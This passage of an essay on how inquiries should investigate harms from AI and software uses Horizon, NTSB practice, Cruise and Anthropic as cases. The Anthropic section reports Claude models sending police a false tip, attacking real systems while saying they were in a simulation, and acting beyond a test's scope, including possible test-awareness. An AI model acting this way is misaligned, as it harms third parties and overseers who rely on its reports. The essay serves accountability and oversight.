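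A human software engineer labelled 30 of the failures and the same ten successes, and wrongly found a mistake in only one success. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, found no mistakes in the successes. Both were much less prone to false accusations, but neither was good at finding the damage. Of the blamed steps that Shen and colleagues could check, 5 of the engineer's 10 and 9 of Claude's 12 showed no drop.

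The study had only one engineer and too few checked steps to rank people against models. Some of the misses reflect the difficulty of the question. In 30 of the 47 failures the agent's chance of success fell gradually, and in simulations even Shen and colleagues' own procedure found the exact worst step only 28% of the time. Still, the study shows that someone can read a log sensibly and pick a step that made no difference.

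Other comparisons give mixed results. In *AlphaDiana*, a model agreed with the two people slightly better than they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.538. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the best model reached about 0.83 when it could run code and tests, below the human score of 0.929. A model is therefore a useful second reader, and its score is a sensible minimum for a human candidate to beat.

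### Knowing the ending, and knowing the client

An expert who reviews an accident already knows that it ended badly. For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of real cases in which a patient had been injured. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

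Those anaesthetists were judging the quality of the care, so this **outcome bias** mainly threatens findings of fault. **Hindsight bias**, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable, affects judgments of probability too. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who were not told the outcome thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those told that a flood had followed thought the city negligent for not paying. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference, so an investigator should withhold the outcome where possible. For example, an engineer can judge whether a chatbot's reply was abnormal without knowing that the user died.

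Experts also lean towards the side that hired them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations and was larger on the scale that left more room for judgment.

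Because the researchers assigned the experts to sides, the gap can't be due to lawyers choosing experts who already agreed with them. In real cases, lawyers' choice of experts would widen the gap. Attributing harm to an AI system requires at least as much judgment as scoring a risk scale, so a similar effect seems likely, though nobody appears to have measured it.

### Whether judges can use an error rate

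Evidence of a candidate's accuracy helps a court only if the judge understands it. In 1993 the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider, among other things, whether an expert's method is testable and how often it is wrong. Many states adopted similar rules. In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges about these ideas. Most supported the role the Supreme Court had described, but only about 5% clearly understood testability and 4% clearly understood error rates.

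The survey probably understates what judges can do, because a judge who can't explain a concept over the telephone may still recognise a badly tested method in court. It is also about 25 years old, and there seems to have been no comparable national test of judges' understanding since. Judges now have better guidance, including a chapter on AI in their reference manual. Martire and Edmond found in 2017 that Australian courts still relied on signs such as seniority, previous appearances and composure under cross-examination. An expert can help by reporting errors as plain counts, such as "I was wrong in 5 of 20 test cases", and saying what the cases were.

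### A test with known answers

An investigator can produce such a count by giving the candidate **seeded cases**, in which somebody has planted the cause. Researchers use auditing games of this kind to test methods for examining models. The procedure below would suit an engineer who claims they can tell whether, and why, a chatbot's software caused a dangerous answer. The number of cases is a compromise between precision and cost.

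1. Write down the claim in one sentence, including the type of system and the records available.
2. Have an engineer who will not do the scoring build 20 cases on a similar system. Plant one fault in each of ten, such as an outdated document or a changed instruction. Leave the other ten without a fault, but make some of them look suspicious.
3. Confirm each planted fault by reruns, and discard any case where removing the fault makes little difference.
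4. Shuffle the cases and give the candidate the same kinds of records as in the real inquiry. Don't reveal how many have faults, who is paying or whether anyone was hurt.
5. For each case, ask for the cause or "no fault", and a probability that the answer is right.
6. Have someone who doesn't know whose answers they are compare them with the key.
7. Give the same cases to an engineer from a neighbouring field and to a current AI model.

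Repeating two or three cases in disguise would also show whether the candidate gives the same answer twice. The cases must be hard enough that skilled candidates do better than unskilled ones. Martire and Edmond report that many proficiency tests in forensic science are so easy that nearly everyone gets them right, so passing one is little evidence of skill.

Suppose a candidate produces these invented results:

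| | Names the planted fault | Says there is no fault | Blames something harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases with a fault | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Ten cases without one | – | 7 | 3 |

The candidate is right in 15 of 20 cases, or 75%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval for the candidate's 75% score runs from 53% to 89%, so the candidate could be excellent or not much better than chance. With the same score on 100 cases, the interval would narrow to between 66% and 82%. Published studies have the same problem. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases before discussing their definitions, with an interval of 50.0% to 86.2%.

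The comparison with other people is just as uncertain. Suppose the engineer from the neighbouring field gets 11 cases right. Only the candidate is right in six cases, only the neighbour is right in two, and they are both right or both wrong in the other twelve. If the two were equally skilled, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. We can use a test of this size to identify a very poor candidate, but it is too small to show that a candidate is slightly better than the alternative.

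The three false accusations may matter more than the total. The candidate finds 80% of real faults but also blames the system in 30% of cases where it is sound. If half of the incidents that reach the inquiry involve a real fault, an accusation from this candidate is right 73% of the time:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

If the system caused the harm in only one incident in ten, an expert who is usually right in the test would be right only 23% of the time when blaming the system. The investigator should therefore ask for a rerun before relying on any accusation.

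The probabilities the candidate gave are also worth checking. If the candidate was "90% sure" of each of ten answers and only six were right, a court should discount their confidence in the real case. Planted faults can be unusually easy to find, so the test would be more realistic if it included a few real incidents whose causes engineers have since confirmed by reruns.

Seeding works for testing judgments about the part of the causal chain inside the machine. An inquiry can test a human-factors specialist in a similar way, using recordings from a simulator in which researchers showed some clinicians a wrong alert and others none. It can't do this for a psychiatrist who says that a chatbot caused a suicide, because nobody can establish the right answer to test against. It can still check whether several psychiatrists, working separately and without knowing who is paying, reach the same conclusion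 from the same file. It should then report their level of agreement and state that nobody knows how often such conclusions are right.

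## Using insiders without letting them judge themselves

Engineers who helped build a system are the most likely to do well on seeded cases about it. They may also lose their jobs, reputations or valuable shares if the inquiry finds that the system caused the harm. Outsiders have less at stake but may need months to learn what the insiders already know.

An inquiry that excludes insiders loses knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as what an ambiguous log entry means or which alarms staff had learned to ignore. But an inquiry that relies on them may accept a wrong description that no outsider can check, as NASA apparently did with the Camry's memory.

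The conflict of interest weakens an insider's denials much more than their admissions. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all incidents involve a fault. An independent engineer reports "no fault" in 95% of the cases where the system is sound and 30% of those where it is faulty. An insider does so in 98% and 80% of those cases respectively. The chance of a fault falls from 50% to 24% if the independent engineer reports "no fault", but only to 45% if the insider does. If the insider admits a fault, the chance rises to 91%, close to the 93% when an independent engineer reports one. Investigators can therefore usually accept an insider's admission that the system failed, but should check a claim that it worked.

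### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office did the opposite for more than a decade. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches, and they had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. From 1999 they kept those accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied. Between 1999 and 2015, hundreds of them were wrongly convicted of stealing because Horizon falsely showed money missing, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it was deciding whether to blame a system it depended on.

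Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution in several Horizon cases. In October 2010 he testified against Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey accused of stealing about £75,000. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, had not received much of the data he wanted, so he could offer the jury only hypotheses about what might have gone wrong. Jenkins answered them with the authority of someone who had helped to design the system. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

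Shortly before the trial, Jenkins had written an analysis of a bug that affected some branches' accounts. When a subpostmaster cancelled a particular step at the end of an accounting period, a shortfall or surplus could disappear from the branch's screen but remain in the Post Office's central records. A note of a meeting between Fujitsu and the Post Office included a warning that the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. Jenkins's analysis reached a Post Office lawyer three days before the trial began, but nobody gave it to Misra's defence. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than the one she had used, but the analysis would still have helped her lawyers argue that Horizon could get a branch's accounts wrong and that Fujitsu did not always tell the branch. After the verdict, the Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped it would deter other defendants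 from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that Jenkins had known about bugs and left them out of his evidence, in breach of an expert's duty to the court. Clarke advised the Post Office never to use Jenkins as an expert again. The Post Office stopped using him, but people he had helped to convict did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood what an expert witness had to disclose, and denied trying to mislead anyone. Even on his account, the arrangement was unsafe, because the court depended on a Fujitsu employee to volunteer Fujitsu's mistakes, and he thought his job was to answer the prosecution's questions.

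#### Two independent experts

About 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court heard a trial about Horizon itself. Jason Coyne was the expert for the subpostmasters, and Robert Worden was the expert for the Post Office. Neither had worked on Horizon. They saw the same material but reached very different conclusions about how reliable Horizon was.

Coyne examined Fujitsu's internal records, including support tickets and a log of known errors that the Post Office at first resisted handing over. Worden gave more weight to the safeguards in Horizon's design, and used statistics to estimate that bugs could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. His estimate depended on assumptions about how evenly bugs affected branches and how many bugs Fujitsu had noticed. The judge, Peter Fraser, rejected the statistics and generally preferred Coyne's evidence. He found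 that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

The experts disagreed less than the parties did. In a joint statement before the trial, they agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts. Juries had never heard this from the insider, but two outsiders with access to the records accepted it, including one paid by the Post Office.

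Insiders also helped the subpostmasters. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team until 2004, testified that its staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Fujitsu's witnesses had to correct their evidence during the case, and Fraser accepted that remote changes were possible. An inquiry can also rely on an insider who never testifies. The Post Office did not call Jenkins, but some of its witnesses repeated information he had given them, so the subpostmasters' lawyers could not question him about it.

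The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. The public inquiry, led by retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, and that the Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. He also recorded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. The volume covers the human cost and compensation, and Williams left most questions of individual blame for later. Compensation was still incomplete in June 2026, when a committee of MPs urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately, the Morning Star reported.

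#### The presumption that computers work

English law made it harder for subpostmasters to challenge Horizon. A 1984 statute required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

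The presumption that a machine was working properly suits traffic lights, since anybody can see when they fail. But the evidence that Horizon had failed was mostly in Fujitsu's files. Defendants needed those files to rebut the presumption, and often could not get them without first showing that something was wrong. The EU's new product liability rules take nearly the opposite approach, because they presume a defect when the party being sued withholds relevant evidence.

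In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a compromise to the Ministry of Justice. Anyone relying on a computer's records would first have to disclose its known bugs, its security standards and any audits. If this material raised doubts or did not exist, that party would have to prove that the records were reliable. The drawback is that every prosecution relying on computer records would have to make these disclosures, including the great majority in which nothing has gone wrong.

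The ministry ran a call for evidence on reform from January to April 2025. It suggested keeping routine material, such as text messages and digital photographs, outside any new rule. That exclusion would be hard to apply to AI, since a phone may now use a model to sharpen a photograph or summarise a message. Anyone preparing an English case will need to check whether the law has since changed.

### How the NTSB uses manufacturers

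The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has long relied on the companies it investigates. After a plane crash, it may invite the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union to join the investigation as parties. An organisation qualifies if its people, products or activities were involved and it can provide staff who have useful technical knowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration is automatically a party to aviation investigations. The NTSB bars lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or people claiming compensation, so the families of people killed in a crash cannot be parties.

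The parties' engineers work in groups led by NTSB staff. They examine wreckage, decode recorders, interview witnesses and check the factual reports for errors. The NTSB's staff then analyse the evidence without the parties. Parties may submit their own written view of the cause, but the Board's members decide the cause.

A party that breaks the rules can lose its place in an investigation. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company publicly blamed the driver while the investigation was under way. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

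The NTSB asked the research organisation RAND to review this system, and RAND reported in *Safety in the Skies* (1999) that the system was under strain. A party may face enormous damages if its own design turns out to be the cause, and its engineers know that lawyers will use whatever the investigation finds. RAND thought the system was least reliable in complex accidents, where the NTSB most needs outside knowledge. It recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent specialists from universities and government laboratories.

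Parties excluded from the analysis still influence it, because they help decide which facts investigators have. If a manufacturer's engineers never mention a relevant test, the NTSB's staff may not know to ask for it. This danger would be greater with AI, because most of the evidence about a chatbot may be on its developer's servers, whereas investigators can recover much of an aircraft's wreckage themselves.

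Federal law also keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) summarises a ruling in a case about a 2019 crash in Florida involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The plaintiffs wanted to use Board reports on other accidents, or at least the factual parts. The judge refused, holding that no part of a Board report is admissible in any civil suit. The plaintiffs could still use 211 accident reports from NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, but only to show that Tesla had notice of a possible defect.

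The ban on using NTSB accident reports in damages suits keeps the agency from becoming an unofficial court and gives companies less reason to fight over its findings. The Board's regulations still allow litigants to use the separate factual reports that its investigators write, but families lose the most independent analysis of the crash and must pay experts to repeat much of it. A future AI investigation board could copy the ban, but would need to publish the underlying records so that families could afford to have experts redo the analysis.

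### Two inquiries run by companies

#### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise staff showed regulators a video of the crash but did not clearly tell them about the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

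Cruise chose its own investigators, hiring the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the taxi. Toyota had hired Exponent during the dispute over sudden acceleration, so it had experience of the work and a commercial interest in being hired again. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Cruise dismissed nine executives after an initial analysis, and in January 2024 it published a version of the lawyers' report with Exponent's findings attached.

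Although the company paid for the work, Exponent found that the taxi had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and lost track of where the pedestrian was, so it pulled over when it should have stayed still. Exponent also thought an attentive human driver would have realised that something had been hit and would not have driven on without checking.

Quinn Emanuel harshly criticised Cruise's leadership, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. It found that staff had relied on the video to show what happened, and that a poor internet connection had sometimes interrupted it. But in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Philip Koopman, the engineer who had testified in the Bookout trial, objected that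 the published reports had left safety recommendations out of their scope. A company that writes an investigator's instructions can exclude questions in advance, even if the investigator answers the rest honestly.

#### Anthropic

Three years later, Anthropic's own staff investigated several incidents in which its Claude models had done things they should not have. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour into four categories, including running commands on other people's servers and getting round restrictions on data. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said the real-world impact was minimal.

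In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the model's instructions forbade creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. An outside investigator would probably treat both the instructions and the model's behaviour as causes, and ask why the test used live websites.

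Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October according to press reports, or 8 October according to its own report. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They could check for themselves what happened to the tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Readers can't make similar checks with organisations that Anthropic's report does not name. Bot Mutiny reported that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

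Anthropic had already shown how a company's first account can be wrong. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises, and described them as closer to operational failures. It had largely accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgment. When its researchers reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thought the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and said the company should not have relied so heavily on the model's own statements.

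The July search had also missed an incident. Anthropic found the records containing it in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. METR's request for records thus led Anthropic to find the omission before METR had analysed anything.

The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had refused to release its logs. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attacks, and he replied that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. Anthropic later published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident with its September report. In the company's tests, one of these safeguards would have blocked all three main incidents, but another would have blocked only two.

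The October report is more candid than the Post Office ever was, and it states that its assessment of these cases may change with further analysis. But Anthropic alone decided which incidents to include, how serious they were and how much to disclose. Cruise had less control over the first two decisions in its inquiry, because outsiders read the company's messages and interviewed its staff.

An outside body may also have a stake. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of a UK AI Security Institute test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside a report by the institute. The institute was independent of Anthropic but not of the incident, because it had designed the test and deliberately left internet access on. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's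 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two bodies disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. With only one report, readers might not have known about this disagreement.

### Safeguards and what they cost

**Let insiders supply facts and outsiders analyse them.** This is the NTSB's rule, and it works best when the inquiry has a way to check each fact. For the sepsis alert, the division might look like this:

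| Question for the supplier's engineer | Check by an outsider |
|---|---|
| What does each entry in the alert log mean? | Compare a sample of entries with the patients' records |
| What faults has this alert had before? | Search the supplier's bug reports and support tickets directly |
| Who can change the records afterwards? | Examine the access logs, and ask former staff |
| Why did the alert come late? | Rerun the system, after writing down the engineer's explanation |

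The engineer should also see a draft of the factual findings and make any corrections in writing, so that readers can see what changed. This process is slow because outsiders have to learn the system. A dangerous product may stay in use in the meantime, so the supplier should be free to make urgent repairs at once, provided it first saves a copy of the faulty version.

Experts tend to lean towards the side that hired them, so a report should disclose who chose the investigators, who paid them, what else they have earned from the company and whether they hope to work for it again. It should also disclose personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough to oversee Anthropic, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and share a building with some of them. Gyges writes that METR would probably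 have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. METR had disclosed these ties itself.

Gyges is right that disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest. But few people can investigate a frontier model, and many of them have worked with, lived with or trained alongside people at the big developers. A strict ban on such ties would leave some inquiries with investigators who are independent but can't do the job. A better compromise is to bar anyone with a financial interest or a close personal tie to the people under investigation, require disclosure of weaker ties, and pay a second analyst from outside the field's social circle.

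Someone other than the company could also choose the specialists. Trout and colleagues want insurers to approve panels of technical specialists in advance and to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. An insurer has its own interest in what the report finds, because its policy may not cover some causes. The injured person should therefore be able to challenge the insurer's choice.

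**Witnesses should owe a duty to the tribunal, and the tribunal should explain it to them.** The duty should cover facts that hurt the witness's own side. Jenkins's case suggests putting it in plain terms, such as "List every fault you know of that could affect these records, including any you think irrelevant." A signed answer makes an omission much harder to excuse. The duty may force an employee to choose between the tribunal and an employer, so inquiries may need to pay for a separate lawyer and protect the employee from dismissal. Some companies will respond by sending a witness who knows less.

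The investigator, not the company, should choose which records to search, and should be able to interview staff without a manager present. METR's agreement on the 2026 incidents comes fairly close to this. Anthropic said the agreement covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. It initially ran for eight weeks, and both sides had to agree to any extension, so the company could in principle have ended the work by letting the agreement expire.

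Access is worth less if the company controls publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's own report. METR staff later saw much more for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could still state its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, but readers could not test the reasoning behind those conclusions.

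Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern. Chat logs also contain users' secrets, and publishing a security flaw before it is fixed may be dangerous. An inquiry can address most of these concerns by letting experts for both sides read the full records under a confidentiality order, with a judge or another neutral person ruling on each redaction. Claimants can then check the findings through their experts, though the public still has to take some on trust.

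## Meeting the courts' rules on expert witnesses

Even an independent investigator who has read every log needs a judge's permission to tell a jury what the logs mean. In US federal courts, the judge decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers both engineers and physicians. Excluding the expert can end a case, because a party with no expert on a technical question often lacks the evidence it needs to reach a jury.

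### What Rule 702 requires

The witness must be qualified "by knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". The party calling the witness must show the judge four more things, listed as (a) to (d) in the rule. The table applies them to the engineer in the pharmacy case, who ran the chatbot 200 times with an out-of-date dosing sheet and 200 times without it.

| Requirement | The engineer could meet it by | The engineer could fail it by |
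|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Having run chatbots that search documents | Having only designed websites |
| (a) The opinion will help the jury | Explaining whether the sheet affected the answer | Telling jurors which witnesses to believe |
| (b) Sufficient facts or data | Making 400 runs on the saved version | Making five runs on today's version |
| (c) Reliable principles and methods | Changing one component and counting again | Asking the chatbot why it gave the answer |
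| (d) Reliable application to the case | Concluding that the answer probably depended on the sheet | Concluding that the sheet destroyed the customer's liver |

The current wording took effect on 1 December 2023. Before then, many judges had left juries to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. The committee that drafts the rules thought this was a mistake. Under the amended rule, the party calling the expert must show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets all four requirements, and the judge must agree before the jury hears it.

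The judge assesses the expert's reasoning and doesn't have to agree with the conclusion. A judge who doubts that the dosing sheet mattered can still admit the engineer's testimony, because choosing between two soundly reasoned opinions is the jury's job.

The amendment also changed (d), which now requires the opinion itself to reflect a reliable application of the method, so an expert who runs a good test still can't overstate the result. The pharmacy's engineer estimated that 72% to 98% of the dangerous answers depended on the sheet, so the engineer could not tell a jury that the sheet was certainly to blame.

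### Three Supreme Court cases

Judges interpret the rule through three decisions. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) was one of the lawsuits that families brought over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Lower courts had rejected the families' experts under a test from a 1923 lie detector case, which required that other scientists generally accept an expert's methods. The Supreme Court held that the federal rules had replaced that test, and that judges had to check for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid and fitted the facts. It suggested asking whether anyone had tested the method, whether it had been through peer review, how often it was wrong, what standards controlled its use, and whether scientists generally accepted it, though no single answer is decisive. The families still lost, because the appeals court excluded their experts again under the new test.

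In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. There would be such a gap if an expert concluded that a chatbot's flattery made a user stop taking a drug, based only on tests showing that the chatbot flatters people. The Court also told appeals courts to overturn these rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two trial judges can rule differently on the same expert and both rulings can survive an appeal.

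*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a burst tyre that led to a fatal minivan crash. The plaintiffs' expert had decided that the tyre was defective largely by looking at and feeling it. The Court held that judges must also screen testimony from engineers and others who rely on experience, using whichever of the *Daubert* questions suit the field. It expected experts to be as rigorous in court as they are in their ordinary work. So if an interpretability researcher would never publish a steering result without suppressing a random pattern for comparison, they shouldn't present one to a jury without that comparison.

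### Qualified to answer which question

In *Berry v. City of Detroit* (1994), the family of a man shot dead by police blamed the city for failing to discipline its officers. Their expert, who had worked in a sheriff's department, testified that lax discipline had led to the shooting, but the appeals court held that his career gave him no basis for that opinion. The judges wrote that a party might call an aeronautical engineer to explain how a bumblebee can fly, since the engineer could apply the principles of flight without ever having seen a bumblebee. A beekeeper with no scientific training could testify that bumblebees always take off into the wind, having watched far more of them than the jurors have.

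In the sepsis case, a nurse who has worked nights on the ward for years can say from experience how staff respond to alerts, and a machine-learning engineer can say why the model scored this patient too low, but neither could answer the other's question. Judge Kuhl made a similar distinction in the social media cases when she excluded Lotte Rubaek, whose expertise was in treating patients.

An expert witness doesn't necessarily need a degree. Brown (2025), in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc*, admitted a witness with no engineering degree in a case about a splitting maul (a heavy axe) whose head had come off and hit its owner in the face. The witness, Mark Lehnert, had designed power tools for decades and held more than a dozen patents. The seller objected that a maul is not a power tool, but the dispute was about how to attach the head to the handle, and Lehnert specialised in joining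 different materials. By the same reasoning, a self-taught engineer who has spent years tracing faults in chatbots could qualify. Being a famous professor might not be enough for someone who has never examined a deployed chatbot.

### Relying on another specialist

*Dura Automotive v. CTS* (2002) concerned polluted groundwater in Elkhart, Indiana. Dura's expert, a hydrogeologist, relied on computer models of groundwater flow that other people at his consulting firm had built. He admitted he was not an expert in such models, and CTS challenged them. The appeals court upheld the decision to exclude his opinion, ruling that a scientist may not be the "mouthpiece" of a scientist in a different specialty.

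Rule 703 still lets experts rely on the kinds of information that others in their field reasonably rely on, so a physician can base a diagnosis on a laboratory result without calling the technician to testify. Problems arise when another specialist's judgment is in dispute. Richard Posner's opinion in *Dura* gives the example of a surgeon testifying in a lawsuit over a missed lung cancer. The surgeon could say that the cancer was too advanced to treat by the time doctors found it, but not that a radiologist should have spotted it earlier on the X-rays.

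A clinician can avoid being a mouthpiece by giving a conditional opinion. In the sepsis case, the physician could testify that if staff had started treatment six hours earlier, the patient would probably have lived. An engineer then has to testify that a sound system would have alerted staff six hours earlier, and answer questions about how they know. If the engineer can support only an alert two hours earlier, the physician's opinion no longer fits the facts, and somebody has to ask the physician what treatment two hours earlier would have achieved.

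A family short of money may want to give the engineer's report to the physician and call only the physician to testify. The judge would probably exclude the physician's testimony about the reruns, because the supplier's lawyers would have nobody to question about them. The rule makes AI cases expensive, but a jury would learn nothing from hearing a physician cross-examined about a model's settings.

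### England, Australia and California

English civil courts control experts partly through procedure. A party needs the court's permission to use an expert, the court can make both sides share one, and experts owe the court a duty that overrides any duty to whoever pays them. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish case, the UK Supreme Court said that expert evidence should assist the court and rest on a reliable body of knowledge, and that the witness should be impartial and have the necessary knowledge. Most English civil trials have no jury, so a judge can hear doubtful evidence and then reject it, as Peter Fraser did with the Post Office expert's statistics.

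Australia's classic test comes from *R v Bonython* (1984), a South Australian case about handwriting. The judge asks whether ordinary people need help with the subject, whether it belongs to a body of knowledge organised or recognised enough for a court to accept as reliable, and whether the witness has learned enough of it. In federal courts and several states, section 79 of the Evidence Act 1995 now applies instead. It admits opinions based wholly or substantially on "specialised knowledge" from training, study or experience, and doesn't mention reliability.

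Section 79 can still exclude a distinguished expert. In *Honeysett v The Queen* (2014), an anatomy professor compared the accused with a robber on security video. Australia's highest court held that his opinion was based on his impression of the images, not on his knowledge of anatomy. A psychiatrist who reads a chat log and says the chatbot sounded manipulative could face the same objection.

The coordinated ChatGPT lawsuits are in California's state courts, which have their own rules. In *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants said the university's failure to complete a clinical trial properly had cost it as much as a billion dollars in profits. The company's expert had assumed it would have become one of the world's leading implant companies. California's Supreme Court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony. The court told judges to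 exclude opinions that are speculative, that use material no expert could reasonably rely on, or that the expert's own material doesn't support. Judges must not choose between competing opinions that pass this test.

California still requires new scientific techniques to be generally accepted among scientists. That could be a serious obstacle for interpretability researchers, because their methods can give conflicting accounts of the same decision by an AI system.

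### Benavides v. Tesla

The clearest example of a US court applying these rules to an automated system is the lawsuit over the death of Naibel Benavides Leon. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued on 26 June, describes the crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's limit of 45 miles per hour, and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

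The car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no warning of them and did not brake. McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later agreed that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

If Autopilot detected too little pressure on the steering wheel, it warned the driver, and after three warnings it locked the driver out for the rest of the drive. The car's log showed that McGee had 23 of these lockouts in three months, or about one on every 100-mile commute. He usually restored Autopilot by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive, which took him two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he had already had one lockout and was one warning away from another.

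The plaintiffs called Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who reconstructs accidents, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems. Tesla did not dispute that either was qualified. It disputed whether they had good reasons for their opinions, and Bloom went through these one at a time:

| Alleged fault | Moore | Cummings |
|---|---|---|
| Poor monitoring of the driver's attention | Admitted | Admitted |
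| Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads | Admitted | Admitted |
| No warning or braking for obstacles | Admitted | Admitted |
| Too little training for owners | Excluded | Admitted |
| Use of "beta" software | Excluded | Tesla did not challenge it |

#### The opinions Bloom admitted

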